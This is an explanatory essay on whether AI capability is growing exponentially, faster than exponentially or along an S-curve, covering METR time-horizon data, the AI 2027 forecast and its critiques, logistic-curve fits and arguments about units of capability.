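The single equation combines several steps, any of which could fail to keep up. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three steps: a higher ECI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort raises ECI further. In November 2026, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which led Davidson to reconsider how strong each step is.

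Davidson now thinks that higher capability scores bring much more useful labour than he had believed, because labour at Anthropic grew a lot while ECI rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

Adding researchers speeds up research less if computers for experiments are scarce. A thousand automated researchers may still have to wait for computers to test their ideas. Anthropic's progress sped up although its training compute did not grow any faster, which counts against the most extreme version of this worry. Davidson finds a milder version more plausible, in which research can go several times faster before compute holds it back. Anthropic's twofold speed-up is too small to test that version. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, and researchers could not find those without more compute.

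Research effort may raise capability less and less as ideas get harder to find. Davidson thinks this last step, from effort to capability, is a bit stronger than he had assumed, since some of the recent progress seems to have come from AI being easier to improve than expected. The evidence for this overlaps with the evidence about labour. Anyone who doubts that AI did much to speed up Anthropic's research has to explain the faster progress by something else, such as more hiring, more compute for experiments or a larger return on the same effort.

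Davidson judges that the evidence favours acceleration but that "it could still go either way". He also distinguishes acceleration from speed, since automating AI research could make progress much faster without making each doubling shorter than the last. In the equation, k would be larger but ε would still be at or below zero. Ord gives the example of research that runs ten times as fast as it would with people alone, which would give the world a decade's progress each year without changing the shape of the curve.

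### How AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model work

The AI Futures Project built both arguments into *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In the story, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and automates coding in early 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, follows about a year later. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full-time, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

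The forecast behind the story predicts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about four and a half months. Each simulation run extends the horizon until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. Lifland set that length at ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, set it at a month and a half. Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth slower than exponential.

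A second mechanism speeds up every run, so even the runs labelled exponential grow faster than exponentially in calendar time. The model measures progress in "2024 months", the progress researchers made in a month at the 2024 pace. It also has a multiplier for how much AI speeds up work on algorithms. This starts at about 1.1 and, in Lifland's version, reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The model averages the multiplier with 1, since better algorithms do not make the supply of computers grow faster. Each calendar day therefore adds a little more progress than the day before.

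The more complicated method first predicts when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then extends the time horizon from that point and adds estimates for the remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real work.

At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced both methods with a single model that covers the period from the present to superintelligence. Its horizon depends on effective compute, the compute used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The first doubling of the horizon takes τ tenfold increases in effective compute, the second takes dτ, the third d²τ, and so on. If d is below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after τ/(1 − d) tenfold increases. For example, if τ is 0.3 and d is 0.92, its median in the model, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.75 tenfold increases. If d is 0.96 instead, it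 takes 7.5.

The claim that longer tasks are easier to add determines d, while the feedback loop determines how fast effective compute grows, because AI that does research improves the algorithms sooner. But Lifland says that investment, chip production and the hiring of researchers can't keep growing at their present rates for long, so if AI does not automate much work within a few years, each tenfold increase will take longer. The new model assumes smaller speed-ups from AI before coding is fully automatic, which is a large part of why its forecast for that milestone is three to five years later than the old model's.

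The model is still very sensitive to d. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing d alone could move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper offers an alternative model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

Lifland chose d partly by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. He used a median of 0.92 because 0.7 matched the past poorly and seemed too aggressive. No single value of d fits both answers, so even if his intuitions are right, the formula only approximates them.

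### titotal's critique and the corrections

titotal examined the original forecast and its code in June 2025, and objected above all to the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time. "Faster than exponential" covers infinitely many curves, and the authors had given little reason for choosing this one. They had also fixed the 10% in every run, although few numbers in the model matter more.

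The date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and how fast the doubling times shrink, so it is the same whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. When a Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival year for superhuman coders was still 2026.

The authors reply that this test changes the starting horizon but keeps the doubling time fixed, when the two should change together. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a horizon of nanoseconds should have a much longer doubling time than today's models, and the whole curve should move later. This answers the objection about starting points well, but it makes the current doubling time even more important, and estimates of that time have ranged from three to seven months.

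Some of the other criticisms led to corrections. The authors had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that this made faster-than-exponential growth more likely. titotal pointed out that shorter delays make public progress look faster than the progress inside the companies, so the adjustment should go the other way. The authors dropped the argument.

titotal also ran the research multiplier backward and found that it was about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. The authors traced this to a bug. Their code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5 as the multiplier halfway to the superhuman coder, which gives 3.06. They had meant to average only the parts above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and this gives 1.87. Fixing the bug delayed the median arrival of the superhuman coder by nine months. With all the other corrections from titotal and another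 critic, it moved from August 2027 to November 2029.

The forecasters had widely shared a graph that did not come from their model. Its caption described doublings that each got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%, and a bug had also applied the 15% to the wrong quantity. The forecasters apologised but said the graph was only meant to illustrate the story. In the more complicated method, titotal found that the code never used the curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores and instead used dates the forecasters had typed in. They replied that the fitted curve had informed those dates, and they made this clearer in the write-up.

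titotal's most serious point survives these repairs. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fit METR's early data almost equally well. One was the AI Futures Project's type of curve, with doublings that shrink by about 8%, and it reached infinity before 2030. The other also grew faster than exponentially but gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030. The authors agree that many curves fit the data. They now put more weight on faster-than-exponential growth than they did in the original forecast, but they defend it with the arguments about AGI and long tasks, not with the fit.

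The remaining disagreement is about how to use a model like this. titotal thinks people should not base important decisions on a model that has neither strong theory nor a good record of matching data. The forecasters answer that people have to plan around some guess about AI anyway, and that a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. They may be right, but their argument supports using the model to explore possibilities more than it supports any particular date, because the date depends mainly on a number nobody has measured.

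### Two kinds of explosive growth

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, questions whether growth of this kind would reach infinity at a finite date. He calls growth that does so "singular" and distinguishes it from growth that outruns every exponential but remains finite at every date. In the equation with ε, any value of ε above zero gives singular growth, but this result depends on the choice of equation. If the rate of improvement is kA log A instead, A grows double-exponentially, so its doubling time keeps shrinking but A never reaches infinity. This could happen if automated researchers learned from each other, making each one slightly more productive as their number grew.

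The two kinds differ much more once the model includes the time it takes to go around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. An AI has to design its successor, train it and put it to work before the successor can contribute anything. Each trip adds a finite amount to A, so A can reach infinity by some date only if the AI systems complete infinitely many trips before then. This requires the generation times to shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, even though those times also shrink toward zero.

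Ord takes a 1985 example of singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed, and AI then takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and infinitely many fit into four years. This happens because each round of improvement takes half as long as the last. If every round took the same time, growth would not reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement per round. Even if each round added A² to an AI capability level of A, growth would only be double-exponential.

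Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better method of pretraining takes months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, and their gains would soon run out if the slow parts stayed the same.

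A lower limit on the generation time would keep A finite in the 40-month example. Suppose that each trip around the loop can at most double A and takes at least a month. The doubling time shrinks as before until about month 31, after 14 doublings, and then stays at one month. From then on, growth is exponential rather than faster than exponential, at about 4,000-fold a year. By month 40, A is about 8 million times its starting value.

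An infinite value can also be harmless, depending on the measure. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops failing. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks METR uses, but it might still be bad at learning new things or having original ideas. AI Futures also limits its claim to the horizon. Its best guess is that ECI will rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, though the rise may speed up over time if AI automates research. The argument from AGI therefore supports an eventual infinity in one measure but is little evidence of how quickly AI will improve in general.

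Ord expects growth in capability to end in any case. He describes a plausible course that begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth then becomes faster than exponential as AI takes over the research and the generation time falls. When the generation time cannot fall any further, growth is exponential again but much faster, and finally it slows and levels off. The ceiling might come from the physical limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks or a lack of data about things people seldom write down. The explosion could also stop well below all of these ceilings because of limitations in the AI that started it.

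## The view that growth follows an S-curve and will level off

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks AI can grow exponentially forever, and Ord expects even explosive growth to level off eventually. People who hold the S-curve view also think the slowdown is near or has already begun, and that growth looks exponential only because the data so far come from the left half of the curve. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that the AI writer Ethan Mollick's evidence for exponential improvement is evidence against it.

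### Why growth runs out

An epidemic is the standard example of an S-curve. At first, almost everyone an infected person meets can still catch the disease, so cases multiply by the same factor each week. Once half the population has had it, half of those meetings can't lead to a new infection, so the growth rate has halved. The factor (1 − y/K) in the logistic formula represents this slowdown, where K is the number of people who can catch the disease.

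Technologies run into limits too. The blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes the S-curve view of AI, cites the airspeed record in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). Engineers made propeller planes faster until the design reached its limit, then did the same with turbojets and later with ramjets. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic reason or official support to develop anything faster.

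Computer processors had a similar history. Their clock speed, the number of basic steps they take each second, rose quickly until the mid-2000s and only slowly after that, because faster chips produced too much heat. Chipmakers began putting several processors on one chip instead, and computers kept getting more powerful. One measure of a technology can therefore level off while the technology keeps becoming more useful.

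Applied to AI, the argument is that each new technique brings quick gains at first and then runs out. Reinforcement learning shows how this could happen. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold without buying more chips. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total training compute.

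Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, drove the recent acceleration on three of its four measures. If developers have already made most of the easy gains from that training, growth should fall back toward its earlier pace.

### Two models fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), a team from the Wharton business school, developed this argument in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The best-fitting curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. If that is right, growth in the time horizon had been slowing for eight months when the paper came out in February 2026.

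They then built a model that multiplies a curve for base capability, meaning what an AI system can do without reasoning training, by a curve for reasoning capability. They tried three shapes for these curves, including an S-curve and a flexible spline, and the S-curve had by far the smallest error. In the fitted model, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Reasoning capability was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, progress in base models was already slowing when reasoning began to drive most of the improvement.

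The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026. After that, the exponential keeps rising and the two-part model levels off.

A theorem shows how a series of techniques that each level off can look like one long exponential. Suppose that capability is the product of three components, each of which doubles every year until it nears its ceiling. Capability grows eightfold a year while all three are growing, fourfold after the first flattens, and twofold after the second. It stops growing only when the third flattens.

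Ge and colleagues prove a general version for any number of equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. In symbols, the product is

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, k is the number of components, α is the gap between their inflection points and σ is the logistic function. The product keeps multiplying until the last component reaches its inflection point at x = kα. By then the product is at least a quarter of its final value, so it has at most two doublings left. Someone who looked only at the product would see years of rapid growth and then a plateau with little warning.

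The theorem fits the history of AI less well than it first seems to. In the example with three components, yearly growth falls from eightfold to fourfold to twofold, so the doubling time lengthens at every stage. The same is true of any product of logistic curves, because the product's percentage growth rate is the sum of its components' growth rates (in continuous time), and a logistic curve's growth rate falls from the start. But the doubling time of METR's horizon has shortened, from about seven months to about four.

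A product of several factors can speed up if a new factor starts to grow late. For example, a reasoning factor might stay at 1 until September 2024 and then begin to rise. This is a sensible description of what happened, but future growth would then depend on whether more such factors appear, which can't be determined from the theorem.

### What the fit depends on

The June 2025 date depends heavily on how the errors were measured when fitting the curve. A least-squares fit is the curve with the smallest total of squared errors. Kwa and colleagues measured the errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts equally for every AI model. Ge and colleagues measured them in the horizon itself for their single logistic curve.

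An early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on METR's original tasks. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, which is 30 times as long. If a curve is fitted by minimizing squared errors in minutes, a miss of the same percentage counts 900 times as much for Codex-Max as for GPT-4. Putting GPT-4's horizon at zero would then add less to the total error than missing Codex-Max's by 4%.

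The shape of the curve therefore depends almost entirely on the models of 2025. The table lists some of METR's measurements for that year on the original tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 48 to 165 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 minutes | 48 to 235 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 68 to 281 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 162 minutes | 75 to 350 |
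| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 |

From o3 to Codex-Max, the time horizon grew by 68 minutes in seven months. That is a doubling time of about nine months, slower than METR's long-run trend. Plotted in minutes, the four points lie close to a straight line, as would points from the middle of an S-curve. The data Ge and colleagues used therefore did show a slowdown, and at the end of the paper they describe growth as plateauing or possibly linear.

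Claude Opus 4.5, which came out within a week of Codex-Max, is not in those data, although METR published its horizon in December 2025. Replacing Codex-Max with Opus 4.5 as the last point cuts the doubling time since o3 from nine months to four and a half, which changes the result from a slowdown to a speed-up.

METR had avoided logistic curves because, when all the data come from the left side of an S-curve, tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Growth on that side is so close to exponential that nobody could detect the difference in time horizons whose uncertainty ranges span a factor of three or more.

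Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part model differently, to the AI models' chances of success on tasks. But they used squared error in the horizon to compare possible shapes for its curves, so the newest models dominated that comparison as well. They also tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. Such a test favors curves with more adjustable numbers, because they can fit chance variation in the data, and the two-part model has more adjustable numbers than METR's exponential. They acknowledge these problems and say that their comparison with METR's curve is not rigorous.

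### The ceilings and the models of 2026

A logistic curve has a ceiling that later measurements can test, and it reaches half that ceiling at its inflection point. The leading models on either side of June 2025 were o3 and Grok 4, with time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. A curve that passes between them with its inflection point in that month would be at about 100 minutes then and would level off at about 200.

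Opus 4.5's horizon was already above the 200-minute ceiling, though its range was wide enough to include 200 minutes. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded the ceiling even at the bottom of the 95% interval that Cotra gives for its horizon, 5.3 hours (about 318 minutes). METR measured Opus 4.6 on the revised tasks, which had raised the horizons of recent models by up to 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% too would bring it to 310 minutes, still just under the bottom of the interval.

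The two-part model allows more growth. If the horizon of Codex-Max had doubled every seven months, it would have been a little over five hours on 6 June 2026, when the reasoning curve was due to reach half its ceiling. The base curve, long past its inflection point, would have been between half its ceiling and all of it. Together, the two curves would have been at between a quarter and a half of their joint ceiling, which puts that ceiling at roughly 10 to 21 hours.

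On 9 June 2026, three days after the projected inflection point, METR (2026) published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR had tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend. It also found that Mythos 5 sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

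This result is weak evidence against the two-part model, which also predicted that growth would stay close to METR's curve until July. In November, Faisal reported that recent AI models had a horizon of a working week. That is stronger evidence against the two-part model, because 40 hours is about twice the highest ceiling in the estimate above. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again by then, but the plateau has not appeared when the model predicted it would.

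The new measurements therefore rule out the curve that bent in June 2025 and are strong evidence against the dates in the two-part model. They don't rule out an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, which would look almost exponential up to now. Ge and colleagues offered their curves only as a plausible alternative, to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. They have a point about fragility, since METR's seven-month trend also failed, in its case by being too slow. Opus 4.6 reached a 12-hour time horizon months before that trend would have reached six hours.

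They also expected a plateau only if no other significant breakthrough occurred. This is reasonable, but it makes the general idea hard to test, because if growth continues, a defender can always say that a breakthrough must have happened. To avoid this, the defender would have to say in advance what separates a breakthrough from ordinary improvement.

Future measurements could also produce a false plateau. The tasks that METR had in May 2026 were unreliable above 16 hours. A series of models that each passed nearly all of them would have had similar measured horizons, even if each model was much better than the last. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "harder to measure" in the title of their November update. A lengthening doubling time would be good evidence for an S-curve only if the tests still contained plenty of tasks that the newest models fail.

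### Alexander's reply

Alexander published his essay in May 2026, after Opus 4.6 had exceeded the single curve. He accepts that every exponential must end, but denies that anyone can tell from this when it will. He awards mock prizes to forecasters who repeatedly predicted the slowdown too early, with first prize going to Ge and colleagues.

The solar power forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* rank second. In edition after edition, the agency predicted that growth in new solar installations would level off, but it kept going. The United Nations' population forecasts rank third. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the UN repeatedly predicted that the fall was about to slow. Birth rates have to stop falling at some point, and South Korea's may have done so recently, but Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

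The airspeed record also supports Alexander's argument. A forecaster who saw propeller planes nearing their limit could have drawn their S-curve correctly and still been badly wrong about future airspeeds, because turbojets were about to start a new curve. Ge and colleagues' theorem describes much the same process. Both sides accept that individual techniques reach their limits, but they disagree about whether the next one will arrive in time.

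Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what causes it. An epidemiologist, for example, can predict the end of an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For people who don't trust any such model of AI, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has.

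He explains the rule with two geysers. If a visitor reads that one last erupted 100,000 years ago, they would be very lucky to see it erupt within the hour. If the other last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. In both cases the visitor assumes they have arrived at a random moment in the cycle.

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. Under the usual formula for the rule, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more. The present era therefore has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner, which is the figure Alexander gives. Its chance of lasting at least seven more years is 50%.

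The 22% depends on the version of the formula and, even more, on the trend's starting date. Alexander calls the seven years both a median and an average, but in this formula it is only the median remaining time. The average is infinite because a few trends last enormously long. A version in which the average is seven years raises the chance that the trend ends within two years to 40%. If the trend is instead dated from the arrival of reasoning models, which were about 20 months old in May 2026, the original formula gives it an even chance of ending by early 2028.

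*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tests the rule on a fashion that ended, the wooden huts on wheels that people once rolled to the beach. In its example, someone updates the prediction every year. For anything that ends, these predictions underestimate the remaining time in the first half of its life and overestimate it in the second, and the last prediction is the worst. If a trend stops after 20 years, the rule predicts at year 19 that it will last another 19.

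A trend also attracts the most attention after it has grown large, which may be late in its life. Because people don't notice trends at random moments, the comparison with a visitor at a geyser is doubtful.

### What would have to run out

A better answer to Alexander is to accept his challenge and treat AI as something people partly understand. Lindy's Law suits things that can last without using up what they depend on, such as an old book that people may go on reading, but exponential growth in compute uses up money, chips and electricity at an exponential rate. The law gives a seven-year-old trend a one-in-eight chance of lasting another 49 years. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year for those 49 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^32, which is impossible.

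If a company spent $10 billion on training in one year and tripled the amount every year, after about eight and a half years it would be spending $100 trillion a year, close to the yearly output of the whole world. Investors would stop funding it long before that, so growth in spending has to slow within a few years, and growth in capability has to slow too unless better algorithms make up the difference.

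This argument is much stronger than "all exponentials end" because it specifies what will run out and by when at the latest. But that date is years away, not in 2025 or 2026, and Alexander can accept most of the argument. He writes that forecasters who study the details expect AI to keep scaling at its current rate for another few years, and perhaps faster after that if AI begins to improve itself.

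The supply of new techniques remains in dispute. Ge and colleagues say the question is whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that it can be answered only with knowledge of the field. A run of successful techniques can stop, as it did with the airspeed record. Three or four kinds of aircraft had followed one another, but the next never came because it was not worth the cost. AI companies have much more to gain from the next technique than anyone had from a faster plane, so a stop of that kind is less likely while investors are still willing to pay. But the next technique may not exist, or researchers may not find it before the gains from reasoning are used up.

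## The view that no exact law holds but progress stays fast

If progress depends on whether researchers find the next technique in time, there is little reason to expect it to follow any exact curve. Several people who follow AI closely accept this and still expect very rapid change. They use "exponential" loosely to mean "fast".

Axios lists three things that the AI industry expects to rise on ever-steeper curves: the technology itself, people's demand for it, and the supply of chips, power and data. Demand can be measured in dollars and power in watts, so doubling either has a clear meaning, but it is much less clear what doubling an AI's ability would mean.

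### Capability has no natural unit

On a good scale of capability, each extra point would mean the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis reviews the main measures of AI and argues that none of them is such a scale. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths, but not 50% better. Similarly, how much better Zinedine Zidane was than an ordinary professional footballer depends on what one counts. He did not run ten times as fast or kick the ball ten times as hard, but the greatest players can earn and win many times more than the rest.

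METR's formula gives a clean example of how much the choice of scale can matter. When β is 1, the formula for the chance of success simplifies to

p = h/(h + t)

where h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task. Suppose that a series of models starts with a horizon of 3.75 minutes, which then doubles every seven months.

| Month | 50% time horizon | Doublings so far | Success on a one-hour task |
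|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 minutes | 0 | 6% |
| 14 | 15 minutes | 2 | 20% |
| 28 | 1 hour | 4 | 50% |
| 42 | 4 hours | 6 | 80% |
| 56 | 16 hours | 8 | 94% |

The horizon grows exponentially, so its logarithm, the number of doublings, grows linearly. Success on the one-hour task follows an S-curve, with gains of 14, 30, 30 and 14 percentage points. An analyst could correctly describe the same models as showing explosive growth, steady progress or a slowdown since month 28, depending on which column they plotted.

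The last column is an exact logistic curve. Substituting the horizon at month m, 2^((m − 28)/7) hours, into the formula gives p = 1/(1 + 2^(−(m − 28)/7)), which has a ceiling of 100% and an inflection point at month 28. For a four-hour task, the inflection point would come at month 42, so the date when growth starts to slow depends on which task the analyst picks.

Even the apparent slowdown disappears if we count failures instead of successes. From month 42, the failure rate on the one-hour task falls from 20% to 11%, 6% and 3% at seven-month intervals, roughly halving each time. Lewis suggests that an autopilot is close to useless until it has eliminated nearly all its errors, whereas an AI that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it seldom succeeded. Late gains are therefore the important ones for an autopilot, while early gains are already important for an AI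 scientist.

Odds look like a more natural unit, though an imperfect one. In this example, the odds of success on a one-hour task double every seven months, and in games, "twice as strong" can reasonably mean twice the odds of winning. But the best chess engines never lose to a human, which would make their odds infinite, and few people would call them infinitely better at chess. The doubling time of the odds also depends on β. If β were 2, each doubling of the horizon would quadruple the odds.

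The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem. Its formula assumes that on every benchmark, going from 20% to 50% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 80%. Lewis points out that other formulas could fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently, though the broad trend would look much the same. The larger worry is that skill at answering benchmark questions may not rise at the same rate as the abilities people care about.

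Lewis also suggests that METR's horizon in particular grows exponentially because the time a person needs for a task may multiply with each step in its difficulty. Someone without the training might need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers quickly, but few people would say the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If AI models gain the same number of steps in difficulty each year, the human time for the tasks they can do multiplies each year. The raw scores fit this account, since a model's horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6% of METR's tasks it completes.

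Lewis notes that if an hour were a fixed unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours to twelve, would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is noisy, and the step is much smaller at the 80% success rate. But the odd result comes mainly from exponential growth itself, in which each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

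Defenders of the exponential claim can reply that hours matter in their own right. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can take over a ten-hour job instead of a one-hour job may save ten times the wages. Lewis grants that this is a reasonable way to think about usefulness, and considers money the least bad measure of all. The amount customers will pay for a better model measures what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much cleverer the model is.

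This reply works, but only for the specific quantity being discussed. A company's revenue or the length of the jobs it can delegate may grow exponentially, but these examples don't support the broader statement that "AI is improving exponentially" unless the speaker says which quantity is meant.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, offers a different defence. It advises them to watch the slope of the line more than the latest point, because whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16 hardly matters. That is good advice about measurement errors, but it does not help with choosing a scale, since plotting success rates instead of hours changes the line's shape as well as its height.

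However, changing the scale doesn't delay when models gain an ability. In the table, they reach 80% on one-hour tasks in month 42 whichever column people plot, and anyone whose job consists of such tasks will notice at the same time. The argument from units is therefore no reason to expect slow progress. A sudden change of pace also survives most changes of scale, because a smooth transformation can bend a line but can't add or remove a sharp corner. The exception is a scale that has a sharp corner itself, as Lewis suspects METR's does.

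### Logarithmic returns on exponential spending

The cost of progress gives another reason to call it linear. Suppose that each doubling of compute C adds the same number of points, b, to a capability score S:

S = S₀ + b × log₂(C/C₀)

Here S₀ and C₀ are the starting values. These are strongly diminishing returns, since the tenth doubling takes 512 times as much extra compute as the first and buys the same b points. But if compute doubles every d months, then log₂(C/C₀) is t/d, and the formula becomes

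S = S₀ + (b/d) × t

The score rises in a straight line because exponential growth in compute exactly offsets the diminishing returns. Returns diminish in a similar way in many industries, where costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles.

By this argument, slower growth in spending would slow progress but not stop it. Suppose compute now doubles every 5.5 months and AI companies' budgets stop growing around 2030. Better and cheaper chips would still give them more compute for the same money. If that alone doubled compute every 16.5 months, progress would continue at a third of its earlier pace, and an improvement that used to take 2.5 years would take 7.5. Progress would stop only if compute stopped growing and nobody found better ways to use it.

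Researchers have quickly been finding more efficient ways to train models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. These gains add to those from extra compute, so the rate of progress depends less on spending than the formula alone implies.

The logarithmic formula and the steady exponential view can agree on every measurement. Under the exponential view's formula, h = k × C^a, the logarithm of the horizon rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute. Calling that logarithm "capability" turns exponential growth in the horizon into linear growth in capability. Under both formulas, slower growth in compute slows progress in proportion. The argument for linear progress therefore depends on a choice of units, and if the argument from units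 is right, nobody can justify that choice in general.

People can test whether returns to compute are logarithmic or follow an S-curve by comparing the gains from successive tenfold increases in compute. If returns are logarithmic, each increase brings the same gain but costs more than the last. On an S-curve, the gains shrink near the ceiling.

### Irregular causes

Neither formula explains why the rate of progress should stay constant, and the history of AI gives reasons to think it won't. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects in March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes progress as a series of waves. A large increase in model size led to GPT-4 in 2023. Reasoning models had transformed mathematics and coding by 2025, and in 2026 Lambert expected another big step from improving the whole process by which AI agents work. He writes that "the bottom of every sigmoid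 feels like an exponential", but his account does not require the waves to be evenly spaced, as Ge and colleagues' theorem does.

Progress also reaches different skills at different times. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Lambert says that researchers solve problems in a field when they focus on it, and that abilities only sometimes spread to other fields. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), invertedpassion describes how companies create this focus. A data company divides the economy into sectors, then into ever narrower kinds of work, such as buying a foreign company mostly with borrowed money. It hires an expert in that work to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and rules for judging success. AI companies buy thousands of these simulations to train their models. A skill may therefore stand still for years, then improve within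 months once somebody builds the training for it.

If major advances arrive irregularly, growth can vary widely from year to year even when it is fast on average. Suppose that advances arrive at random, two a year on average, and that each one triples the time horizon. In a typical year the horizon would grow ninefold. But there is a chance of e^(−2), or about 14%, that a year brings no advance and the horizon stays flat, and a chance of about 14% that it brings four or more and the horizon grows at least 81-fold. A line fitted to two years of such data could give almost any doubling time.

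The best objection to this argument comes from the same model. If an average of 200 small advances arrive each year and each adds 1.1%, the horizon still grows about ninefold a year, but the number of advances rarely differs from its average by more than 15%, so the trend would be nearly straight on a logarithmic chart. METR's six-year trend was fairly straight, which suggests that small improvements produced much of the growth and that large breakthroughs mattered less than people remember.

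Even so, many small advances produce steady growth only while they keep arriving at the same rate. That rate can change when companies hire more researchers, buy more computers or let AI do more of the research. The horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to under four, which is hard to explain as chance variation if small advances arrive at a fixed rate. So the evidence favours something between the two models, with long stretches of regular growth and occasional changes of pace that no one could predict from the earlier data.

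Opinions can shift just as suddenly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. After three months of watching AI improve at verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, he expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Patel thinks that AI will soon match the best human AI researchers and that its discoveries will then bring progress to every field. If he is right, the unevenness between AI's skills is temporary.

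Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions that last step. METR's finding that research at Anthropic had sped up is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but not that the automated researchers could quickly master other fields, where progress may have to wait for people to collect data. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he has not studied it enough to argue for it.

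### People who expect fast, uneven progress

Lambert has stated this position most fully. He expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, but thinks that in hindsight the trend will look "more linear than exponential". He gives no scale for that comparison, so it is best read as a rejection of runaway growth. He argues that AI will become central to AI research, but that friction will offset much of the benefit.

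One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's pretraining loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about software that would design AI models automatically, but that software never changed his job. Another source of friction is competition within companies over who gets the computers, and better AI does little to settle it.

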